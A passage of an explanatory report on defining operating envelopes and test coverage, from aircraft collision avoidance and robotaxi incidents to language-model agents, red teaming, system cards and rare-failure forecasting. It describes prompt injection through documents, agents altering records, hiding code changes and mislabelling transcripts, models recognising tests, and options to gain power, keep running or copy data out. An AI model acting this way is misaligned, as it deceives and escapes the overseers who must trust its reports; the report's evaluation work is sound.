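| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet a minute | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine possibilities | 9 |

Multiplying the bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. The team first put the intruder in level flight, as in its existing simulations, and merged the nine previous advisories into one bin. This reduced the total by 99.7%, to 192,000 combinations (100 × 32 × 60).

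Next came a limit based on physics. The study counts a vertical separation of less than 100 feet at closest approach as a conflict. An aircraft that can climb or descend at 3,200 feet a minute moves at most 53.3 feet a second, so with τ seconds left it can close a gap of at most 53.3τ feet. The largest altitude difference that can still lead to a conflict is therefore

h_max(τ) = min(1500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

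With ten seconds left, h_max is 633 feet, so the team excludes an encounter in which the aircraft are 1,000 feet apart. With about 26 seconds or more left, h_max equals the ODD's 1,500-foot limit, so it excludes no encounters.

The team also dropped encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. The physical limit removed about a fifth of the 192,000 combinations, and this rule removed half of the rest, leaving 76,416.

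The researchers then matched 1.97 million recorded states from their earlier simulations to these combinations. The states fell into 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%), and into only 2,001 of the final 76,416 (2.62%). Each combination the simulations reached held about 300 states on average, so the simulations had repeatedly returned to the same small region. The method discards as irrelevant more than two thirds of the combinations they reached.

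The low figure is not a flaw in those simulations, because nobody had designed them for coverage. Testers can use the list of empty combinations to create new simulations. Covering every combination is a much stricter standard than covering every pair of parameters. With three variables of 100, 60 and 32 bins, 6,000 well-chosen tests can cover every pair of bins, while covering every combination takes 192,000.

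### What "complete" leaves out

The largest cut rests on assumptions about the tests rather than on physics, since real intruders climb and descend. The intruder flew level in all the recorded states, so those states can occupy at most 58,095 (6,455 × 9) of the original 55 million combinations, or about 0.1%.

If the intruder can also move at 3,200 feet a minute, the greatest closing speed doubles and h_max at ten seconds rises from 633 feet to 1,167, so the encounter at 1,000 feet becomes relevant again. Stefani and colleagues explain how to adjust the limit this way, but their count of 76,416 does not include the adjustment.

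The previous advisories were merged because they are used to keep the system's advice consistent and do not describe the aircraft's positions. But the public VerticalCAS code uses a separate neural network for each previous advisory, so a test of one network would count as filling a bin for all nine.

The rule about diverging aircraft is flawed even when the intruder flies level. If an aircraft is 50 feet below an intruder and descending at 300 feet a minute five seconds before they pass, it will descend another 25 feet and pass 75 feet below the intruder. That counts as a conflict, but the rule discards the encounter because the aircraft are moving apart. By volume, such cases make up only about 500 of the roughly 76,000 diverging combinations that the rule removes. However, they are among the most dangerous, and the paper describes its cuts as preserving every safety-relevant combination.

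Diverging encounters also matter because the system should not interfere in them. If a pilot were safely descending away from an intruder and the system instructed the pilot to climb, it would create a danger. In NASA's terms this is a must-not-work function, and tests that use only converging aircraft would not check it.

Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that even a test in every remaining combination would not show that the system behaves correctly there. Each bin spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet a minute of vertical speed and one second. One successful test at a random point in a bin rules out only failure rates above 95%, at the usual 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 successful tests in each bin, or 23 million in all. A computer can run a network this small that many times, but the same number of realistic camera scenes would take far more computing.

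### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

Counting bins gives equal weight to common and nearly impossible encounters. Wiesbrock's probabilistic operational design domain (ODD) assigns a probability to each class of conditions. Engineers specify how common each condition is and how conditions depend on one another, such as how temperature depends on season. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations, and testers draw their tests from this model.

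Tests that cover every category completely can still give different accuracies if the proportions differ. For example, a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs will have a measured accuracy of 94% on 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, but 86% if those numbers are reversed. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a representative test there would give 90.7%.

Wiesbrock also derives the number of random tests needed to tell an acceptable system from an unacceptable one. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate, and p the lower rate that developers expect. If α is the permitted risk of rejecting a system that fails at rate p, and β the permitted risk of accepting one that fails at rate p₀, the number of tests must be at least

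n = (z_α√(p(1 − p)) + z_β√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²,

where z is 1.645 for a risk of 5%. With p₀ at 1%, p at 0.5% and both risks at 5%, the formula gives about 3,100 tests. For rates 10,000 times lower, it gives about 31 million.

A representative average can also hide poor performance for one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train must not miss a person on the track more than once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If the groups are the same size, the average roughly meets the requirement, although the rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. Wiesbrock proposes setting the same limit for each group and testing each separately.

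Testers can combine a probabilistic ODD with bin coverage by deliberately filling rare bins and then weighting the results by frequency, as in importance sampling. Weighting cannot supply a result for an empty bin, however. Testers also need a source for the probabilities. National statistics exist for dogs and cats, but the probability of a person crossing a railway in fog may be only a guess.

### Deriving the ODD from experience

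Another approach is to let recorded data define the ODD. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a bell-shaped function around each recorded state. Its value αᵢ(x) is 1 at the state itself and falls towards zero with distance. The overall score of a new condition x is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x))…(1 − α_N(x)),

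and x lies inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. At a distance of one width of the bell, each function has a value of about 0.61. Three recorded states at that distance give a score of 0.94. The threshold for the vertical collision-avoidance system was 0.9923, which takes six.

The researchers had 622,110 recorded states for that system, and they knew the true ODD. More than 99% of the test points that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But it identified only 59% of the points that belonged, because no recorded states were near the rest.

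The researchers compared the new method with the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data. When they removed a block of conditions from the data, the hull still included 55% of test points from that block. The new method included 4%, or 0.6% once the researchers marked conditions in the block as forbidden. The hull is therefore a poor guide to where a system has experience, even though any point inside it might look like interpolation.

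The more serious limitation is that the data show where a system has operated, even if it was unsafe there. Christensen and colleagues warn that unsafe conditions in the recordings stay inside the ODD, and valid conditions missing from them stay outside. NASA's managers made a similar mistake before the Challenger accident when they took the success of earlier flights with O-ring erosion as evidence of safety. The method could still be valuable for warning that a vehicle is entering unfamiliar conditions, and an expert can compare its boundary with the one written by hand.

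### Distribution shift and neighbouring inputs

A system can pass tests throughout its ODD and still do worse in service because conditions there differ from those in the test data. Engineers call this distribution shift. Sometimes only the frequency of each kind of input changes. In a country with three dogs for every cat, the accuracy of Wiesbrock's network would fall from 90.7% to 87.5%, and testers could predict this by reweighting their results. Reweighting would not work if the owner fitted a camera that rendered colours differently, because the network might then recognise a smaller share of both cats and dogs. Christensen and colleagues have not tested their method under distribution shift.

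Learned systems can also give different answers to nearly identical inputs. For example, a simplified classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog". One picture scores 5. The numbers in the image run from 0 to 1, and an attacker may change each by 0.03, which is barely visible. By moving every number in the direction that lowers the total, the attacker reduces it by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.03, or about 9.2, and the classifier's answer changes from "cat" to "dog". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the total by less than 0.2.

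Many real networks, though nonlinear, behave roughly linearly over small distances. Thousands of random tests near an image may therefore pass even though an equally close input produces a wrong answer. VerticalCAS has only a handful of inputs, so small changes to them can add up much less than small changes to the many pixels of a camera image.

Training on altered images helps but has not solved the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that their best network classified about 94% of small photographs correctly, but only 74% after an attacker had changed each pixel value by up to 3% of its range. People classified about 90% of the attacked images correctly, so some of the alterations had made the pictures ambiguous. The 74% figure does not predict accuracy on the road, because the changes caused by fog and dirt are not chosen to do the most damage, as an attacker's are. But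 the result undermines the assumption behind bins, that a system's performance on one input shows how it will perform on similar ones.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, it then tried to pull over with her underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

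The engineering consultancy Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the car had misclassified it as a side impact. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles. According to the recall notice, the software could make a car pull out of traffic after a collision when it should have stayed where it was.

A city street at night, with pedestrians, was well within the conditions for which Cruise had designed the car. The failure was in how the car tried to reach safety. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but it is the worst response when a person is under the wheels. A "minimal risk condition" therefore depends on the circumstances, and here the car responded wrongly because its software had misjudged what it had hit. Testers could look for this by fault injection, making the software misjudge a simulated collision and observing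 what the car does next.

Driving more miles would have been a slow way to find the problem. Cruise estimated that, without the software change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver.

### The San Francisco power outage of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

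Waymo said in a statement a few days later that its cars are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding, and the outage caused so many requests at once that some cars waited too long for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It promised to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

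Developers usually write an ODD for a single vehicle, and one vehicle at one dark junction would probably have passed its test, but the limit that mattered applied to the whole fleet. As a hypothetical example, 20 remote workers who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car meets a dark signal every five minutes and requests help at one in three, 600 cars send 40 requests a minute. With 900 cars, the rate rises to 60, so the queue at first grows by 20 a minute even though the junctions are no harder.

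Repeating the single-car test on different days would not reveal the queue, because the cars would not request help at the same time. Testers would have to simulate a city-wide outage with the whole fleet, its remote workers and perhaps a failing mobile network. The written conditions would also need to include the number of cars waiting for help, which no sensor on an individual car can measure.

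## General-purpose AI: can its operating envelope be defined, 2023 to 2026

A robotaxi company can list the streets and weather its cars must handle, but the developer of a large language model, which produces text and computer code in response to almost any request, usually has no such list. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf, a safety engineer writing for the security consultancy Trail of Bits, argued that the risks of a general model are "intractable" to evaluate because it has too many possible uses. Khlaaf proposed defining an operational design domain (ODD), a written statement of the permitted conditions, for each intended use and having assessors examine the risks of each use separately.

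She compared this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no standard procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She thought it unproductive to insist on evaluating a model for every conceivable task before evaluating it for any.

Some AI researchers treat a model as safe if it does what its developers intend, a goal they call alignment. Khlaaf objected that an intention is only a requirement, and that a system can meet its requirements and still do harm. For example, an automated car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. It could do so and still force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply, so a separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary when that would happen.

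### An ODD for a refund agent

Khlaaf's version of an ODD has five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system that could lead to harm, protected characteristics such as age and race, and assets such as money and data. Assessors choose an application, go through combinations of the other categories, and record each hazard with its trigger, effects and risk. In one of her examples, a skin-cancer classifier misses cancers in patients with dark skin because its training data included too few such patients. She rates the severity as critical and the frequency as probable.

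Choosing one application makes the work manageable. Khlaaf lists eight main kinds of people, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which give 1,064 combinations. Assessing all 17 of her applications would raise the total to 18,088, before assessors consider the parts of the system. Estimating the frequencies is harder. Her proposal does not cover how to do it, and she notes that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

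These categories help people look for hazards, but they set few limits that a tester could check. Later work on agents (language models that can use tools such as databases and web browsers) is more specific. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent's operational envelope partly by the actions it may perform, the subjects it may reason about, and the properties that must hold in every run.

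A hypothetical agent that handles refunds for a Canadian furniture shop might have this ODD:

| Condition | Permitted range | Off-nominal case inside the range | Response outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | English and French | A message that mixes the two | Pass the customer to staff |
| Input length | Up to 5,000 words | A long complaint with the order number at the end | Ask for a shorter message |
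| Tools | Order database, refunds, email | The database returns two orders for one number | Block any other tool |
| Permissions | Refunds up to $200 | Two refunds of $150 on one order | Require approval from staff |
| Users | Signed-in customers | A customer who asks on behalf of a relative | Withhold order details |
| Length of task | Up to 30 actions | A payment system that keeps failing | Stop and hand over |

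Testers could divide these ranges into classes and cover every pair of classes with a few dozen tests. But the table leaves out what the customer's message means. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible strings of 50 words. Most are nonsense, but a single class still includes both "my chair arrived broken" and a false claim to be the shop's manager. Five variables were enough to describe an encounter between two aircraft for VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance system, but nobody has a comparable short list for a request in ordinary language.

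Some of the limits do not depend on the model's understanding. The refund software can reject any payment above $200 regardless of what text the model produces, and a tester can check this at $200 and $200.01. A rule that the agent may discuss only furniture orders is much weaker, because the model has to recognise when a conversation has left that subject. This matters because, according to *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), acting outside the certified domain invalidates every guarantee that depends on that domain.

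The refund agent is also an easy case because it is domain-specific. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes such agents from general-purpose ones, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet. If the developer of a general-purpose agent filled in the same table, most of the permitted ranges would be "any".

### Why a list of uses may not work

In November 2026 Anthropic released two AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that they helped engineers move software between systems, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black-hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. An operational design domain (ODD) broad enough to include all of this would exclude very little. Customers pay for that breadth, and they find uses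 that the developer never considered. If every use had to be assessed first, many of the benefits would arrive late or not at all.

Khlaaf and her critics could agree that nobody can list every use of a general model, but they draw different conclusions from this. She would have people assess the uses they intend, and her framework is also meant for organisations that deploy a model they did not build. The furniture shop could do this, but someone who asks a chatbot at home about medicines, contracts and wiring will not, so that person relies entirely on the developer's tests.

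Adversaries are a more serious difficulty because, unlike gusts of wind, they search for a system's weaknesses. An attacker can try thousands of phrasings and publish the one that works, so an input that testers considered extremely rare can become common within a day. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document or email that an agent reads (prompt injection), so that a nominal request from an honest user leads to an attack. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) notes that safety assurance usually concentrates on intended use within an operational design domain (ODD) rather than on adversarial use.

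Long, a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, has a broader objection. Engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. If they draw it too tightly, they overlook risks they are responsible for, and if too widely, they have to address risks they cannot control. Long argues that anyone who applies such methods to highly capable AI immediately faces unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, a field that studies what an agent is and how it can reason about a world it is part of.

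An agent that can write new software, start other agents or persuade a person to do something for it could change its system's boundary while running, whereas a pump's boundary stays where the engineer drew it. For very capable systems, this supports Long's argument. Much of the difficulty with present systems is of a kind that engineers in other industries already have methods for studying. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines the system to include the developers who oversee an agent, the software that checks its output, the monitoring and the company's policies. Hazards can arise from interactions among these even when no component has failed.

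Developers sometimes bring their evidence together in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) thinks that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover expects attempts to rest on unprincipled judgements made under commercial pressure to approve. This objection applies fully when the possible harm depends on what the model itself knows or can do. It applies much less to the refund agent, because the payment software limits how much money the agent can lose.

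Even a good list of uses might leave out the condition that matters. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) cites a programmer who evolved a program to classify images and got suspiciously good results. The images came from two databases, one slower than the other, and the program was timing how long each picture took to arrive. A tester would have had to vary the speed of the databases, not the pictures, to reveal this, and hardly anyone would list database speed in the ODD of an image classifier.

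Korzekwa also objected to the usual sequence of building a product, testing it and then releasing it, because an AI system can cause harm before release. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity tests. An ODD that covers only customer use would not apply to such tests. Korzekwa accepted that rules like those for product safety might still be part of an effective approach.

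### Testing without a written envelope

AI laboratories test many conditions that no ODD specifies. In red teaming, people or other models try to make a model produce harmful output. The term comes from computer security, where a red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. Khlaaf thought that AI red teams were actually doing boundary or stress testing, which uses extreme inputs to look for unknown failures. But boundary testing requires a known limit, so that testers can choose values on either side of it. Without written limits, a red team has to guess where they lie and cannot calculate what share of them it has tried.

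Anthropic automates part of this search. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, the company runs 2,300 test sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In each session, an investigator model writes instructions for the model under test, simulates its users and tool results, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A separate model then scores the tested model's behaviour on about 30 measures.

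This resembles the adaptive stress testing of ACAS X, except that the search program in that work was given the probability of each disturbance. Nobody has such probabilities for conversations, so the audit finds examples but doesn't show how common they are. Even if all 2,300 sessions had been independent, drawn at random from real use and free of failures, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 770. A service with 10 million conversations a day could still have about 13,000 failures daily.

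The search also starts from scenarios people thought of. To look more widely, Anthropic researchers explored simulated workplaces where an agent's failure would plausibly cause harm. They found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Developers can measure such cases and build safeguards against them.

Laboratories publish many of their results in system cards, reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes tests with single requests and long conversations, tests of the model as a coding agent and as an agent that operates a computer, and prompt injection attacks. Because safety training can hide what a model is able to do, testers also measured how well a variant with less of it could run a simulated influence campaign. After the Challenger accident, engineers similarly cut channels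 through a motor's insulation to see how the parts behind it would behave.

Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 5, mainly when the requests concerned illegal substances. In long conversations it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations, so single-request tests were a poor substitute for tests of long conversations.

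As an agent, the model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. NASA's engineers faced the same conflict between must-work and must-not-work functions when they designed the trigger for a solar array. Anthropic ran these agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so the results describe the model, not the product customers receive. Leaving out the safeguards at least made the tests more severe than real use. The Shuttle's ground firings were less severe than flight because their putty was unusually good.

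The card's summary compares these results with those of earlier models but gives no rate of harmful responses that would have stopped the release. Without such a limit, small declines can add up. If a model refuses 99% of malicious requests and each of its next five successors refuses half a percentage point fewer, each comparison will show only a slight decline, but the share of malicious requests that succeed will rise from 1% to 3.5%. NASA's managers accepted O-ring erosion in a similar way, by comparing the damage on each flight with the damage on earlier ones.

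In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic's next card, for the 5.2 models, reports how often Mythos 5.2 apparently recognised a test but includes little about how this changed the model's behaviour.

### What a design margin could mean

Engineers can calculate a design margin only if the worst expected condition and the point of failure lie on the same scale. This is true of a few properties of an agent, such as the number of actions it takes in a task. If the refund agent works reliably for up to 90 actions and its ODD stops it at 30, the margin is a factor of three. Testers can measure this margin by giving the agent longer and longer tasks, provided failures increase gradually rather than starting suddenly at, say, 25 actions when a particular tool is slow.

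Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses "safety margin" in a different sense. It describes a "wider safety margin" in the classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests about cybersecurity. Anthropic accepts that they will also block some harmless and borderline requests.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1, and dangerous requests normally score above 0.8. Blocking everything above 0.5 leaves a margin of 0.3 for errors in the score. If 0.2% of harmless requests score above 0.8 and 1% score above 0.5, the lower threshold wrongly blocks another 8,000 of every million harmless requests. It also catches dangerous requests that the classifier scores a little too low, but not one that an attacker has reworded to score 0.1.

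Early company policies on dangerous capabilities contained another kind of margin, measured in computing power. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in method. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase. It also called for warning levels low enough that a model would not reach a dangerous level between rounds of tests.

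This resembles flight testing in small steps, but a small step in compute can greatly increase what a model can do. Suppose a harmful task has 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and a fourfold increase in effective compute raises a model's success rate on each step from 95% to 99%. The model's chance of completing the whole task would rise from 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰) to 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). Testers would go from seeing almost no successes to seeing more than one attempt in three succeed.

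People can also make a model more capable after training by giving it better tools or more time to work, so both companies' policies called for new tests after three months of such improvements. Advances in training methods are another complication. *Overview*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that an index of model capabilities had begun to rise between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when analysts judge the faster rise to have started. Anthropic attributed the change to advances by human researchers. Effective compute is supposed to include such advances, but researchers can estimate the adjustment only after comparing the new methods with the old.

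A compute buffer is even less informative about how a model will tend to behave. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can respond differently to a hidden instruction because their training data and safety training differ. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". As Mulloy read it, the Shuttle's temperature limit had a similar weakness, because it applied to the average propellant temperature while the danger was in the much colder joint.

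In its 2026 assessments, Anthropic uses thresholds that describe what a model could help people do. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. One with "CB-2" capabilities could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In September the company judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. These thresholds relate more directly to harm than thresholds based on computing power do, but a model's distance from them is harder to measure.

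Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November system card, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 but complained that Anthropic did not specify what higher score would have changed its conclusion. In one exercise, no expert team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, yet 27 of 32 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Evaluators cannot calculate a margin without knowing whether a feasibility score of 4 or 8 would be dangerous.

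The extent to which AI speeds up AI research has at least been estimated numerically. In September, Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of its pace of development because of AI. Mowshowitz cites a November estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that AI was accelerating research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 remained below the company's risk threshold for automated AI research. If METR's estimate and Anthropic's doubling measure the same thing, the margin was about 5%, much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

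Westover objects that even a precisely known threshold would not be enough. A driver who plans to brake just before a cliff has to know how well the brakes work as well as where the edge is.

### Comparisons with older engineering

*Reflections on safety*, an article by a former spacecraft test engineer on the OECD's AI policy site, uses the Challenger disaster to criticise developers who enlarge their models before evaluating the risks. It cites Feynman's finding that Shuttle managers put the chance of losing a vehicle at one in 100,000, while engineers put it at one in 100. The programme lost two Shuttles in 135 missions.

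The warning against treating survival as evidence of safety also applies to AI. A model that has done no serious harm in mild conditions may still do so when it has new tools or a determined attacker targets it. But departures from the design are harder to recognise in a language model than they were in the Shuttle's joint. The joint's design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion was a clear warning, whereas developers have no equally exact prediction for most of a language model's behaviour.

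The article also recommends the culture of SUBSAFE, a US Navy programme that certifies the integrity of submarine hulls. The Navy has not lost a certified submarine since the programme began in 1963. Watertightness is a narrow property that inspectors can check. Its closest counterparts in AI are probably the barriers around a model, such as the software that controls its network access, rather than the model's answers.

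*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a forum post from April 2026, recommends staged tests, independent checks and a body with the authority to halt development. It reports that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate that same model. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tools meant to measure it. The post proposes giving outside evaluators at least 60 working days, three times the minimum it attributes to the EU's code of practice.

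NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon before any crew had flown the lunar module, partly because the module was late. It also launched the first Saturn V rocket with all three stages live instead of testing them in flight one at a time. The paper is therefore wrong to state that Apollo skipped no step and redefined no milestone because of the schedule. Independent checks are still a good idea for AI, and they do not require a fully defined operating envelope. Apollo's step-by-step approach is harder to copy, because each step rehearsed part of a mission that NASA had already defined, and a general-purpose model has no single mission.

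Flight testing fits AI better than product safety does in one important way. Korzekwa's criticism of product safety was that harm can occur before release. Test pilots have always assumed this, so they go in small steps and check a prediction at each one. A laboratory could similarly give a new agent few permissions and a small group of users, predict how often each kind of failure will occur, and widen access only if the results match. The comparison fails if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, which an airframe cannot do.

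Khlaaf also discusses "production excellence", British nuclear regulators' term for building software by rigorous methods. She doubts that it can be as effective for AI as for conventional software, since a carefully built training program can still produce a model with unwanted behaviour. The nuclear practice of limiting the reliability that anyone may claim for one program, and adding a separate protection system, is easier to apply to AI. In the furniture shop, the ordinary payment software that enforces the $200 limit is such a system. If the shop instead used a second language model to approve refunds, the same misleading message might cause both models to fail, so two models could be little safer than one.

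## Estimating rare failures of language models before release, 2024 to 2026

A language model that misbehaves once in 10 million queries has about a 0.1% chance of doing so in a test of 10,000. If people send it a billion queries, it will misbehave about 100 times. By the 3/n bound, 10,000 tests without a failure rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000. A model with that rate would fail 300,000 times in a billion queries. Ruling out a rate of one in 10 million would take 30 million tests without a failure, and a person or a program would have to judge every answer.

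*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), formally defines the problem. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a yes-or-no test C of the output, the task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 for an input x drawn from D, even when ordinary sampling would find no such case.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested estimation methods on small models, where the rare event was a particular next token (a word or part of a word). Importance sampling, which tests likely failures more often and corrects for the oversampling, did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activity. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events, while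 an extrapolation method overestimated their probability. False zeros are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer could take them as evidence that the model is safe.

### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring how close each test query comes to causing a failure by its elicitation probability, the chance that the query makes the model produce a specified behaviour. A test without failures can still be informative, because a query with an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 is much more worrying than one at one in a billion.

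If the behaviour is one exact sentence, a computer can multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token. For a broader behaviour, testers sample many answers to the same query and count how many show it. They then convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. A probability of one in a million scores −2.6, one in 1,000 scores −1.9, and one half scores 0.4.

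The forecast uses only the ten highest scores. If the test has m queries, the method assumes that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries would score above the i-th highest. Writing S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ, the researchers fit a straight line to these ten points:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The score that one query in n exceeds is the point where S equals 1/n, so

ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.

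Converting this score back, with p = exp(−e^(−ψₙ)), gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

For example, suppose the line puts the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 queries at 10⁻³, and a is −3. A thousandfold increase in queries divides the exponent by ten, so the forecast for a million queries is 10^(−0.3), or about 50%. A model that looked fairly safe in the test would probably receive a query that makes it fail half the time. The forecast depends heavily on the slope, and would be 29% if a were −4 and 80% if a were −2.

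The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three standard distributions, and of these only the Gumbel distribution has a straight tail on this scale. Jones and colleagues argue informally that the tail should be Gumbel, but testers can check this only within the range of their data.

The same line can also forecast the share of queries above a dangerous threshold and the chance of at least one failure over a whole deployment. That chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to cause a failure. For example, a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

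### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 sentences containing dangerous biological or chemical information and generated 100,000 queries designed to elicit each one. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the risk for up to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. According to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, 86% of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk for 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the query-set sizes they tried, their method's average error in the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability was 1.7, compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a log-normal curve.

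They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose options that increased its power, kept it running or copied important information to the outside. They asked it multiple-choice questions and varied the instructions that gave it a job, such as health assistant. Their method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice had an average error of 0.05, against 0.12 for the log-normal method. The advantage was much smaller on questions where no instruction in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. The errors on those questions were 0.14 for their method and 0.18 for the log-normal method.

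Testing for an exact sentence can also miss the same dangerous advice given in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

These experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 10,000 tests to a billion queries takes five. Jones and colleagues expected the method to extend to larger deployments because this needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But the plot cannot show whether the line stays straight beyond the tested range, just as the O-ring data could not show whether the fitted curve held 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch.

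### Estimating the elicitation probability of one query

The forecast also depends on good elicitation probabilities, which a single answer per query estimates poorly. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without any wording designed to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

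To avoid so much sampling, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity as it ran. They sampled answers from the unsafe version, used an automated judge to identify the harmful ones, and corrected for the change with importance sampling, applied to the answers instead of the queries. They weighted each answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would.

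Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 attempts, and the unsafe version does so once in five. If we drew 500 samples from each, there would be about a 95% chance of finding no harmful answers from the original, while the unsafe version would produce about 100.

The weights can vary enormously because the probability of a long answer is a product over all its tokens. If one model assigns each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the other does, its probability for the whole answer is about 17,000 times higher. A few answers can then dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by blending the two models' probabilities, or by using the unsafe version to generate only the start of an answer and the original to finish it.

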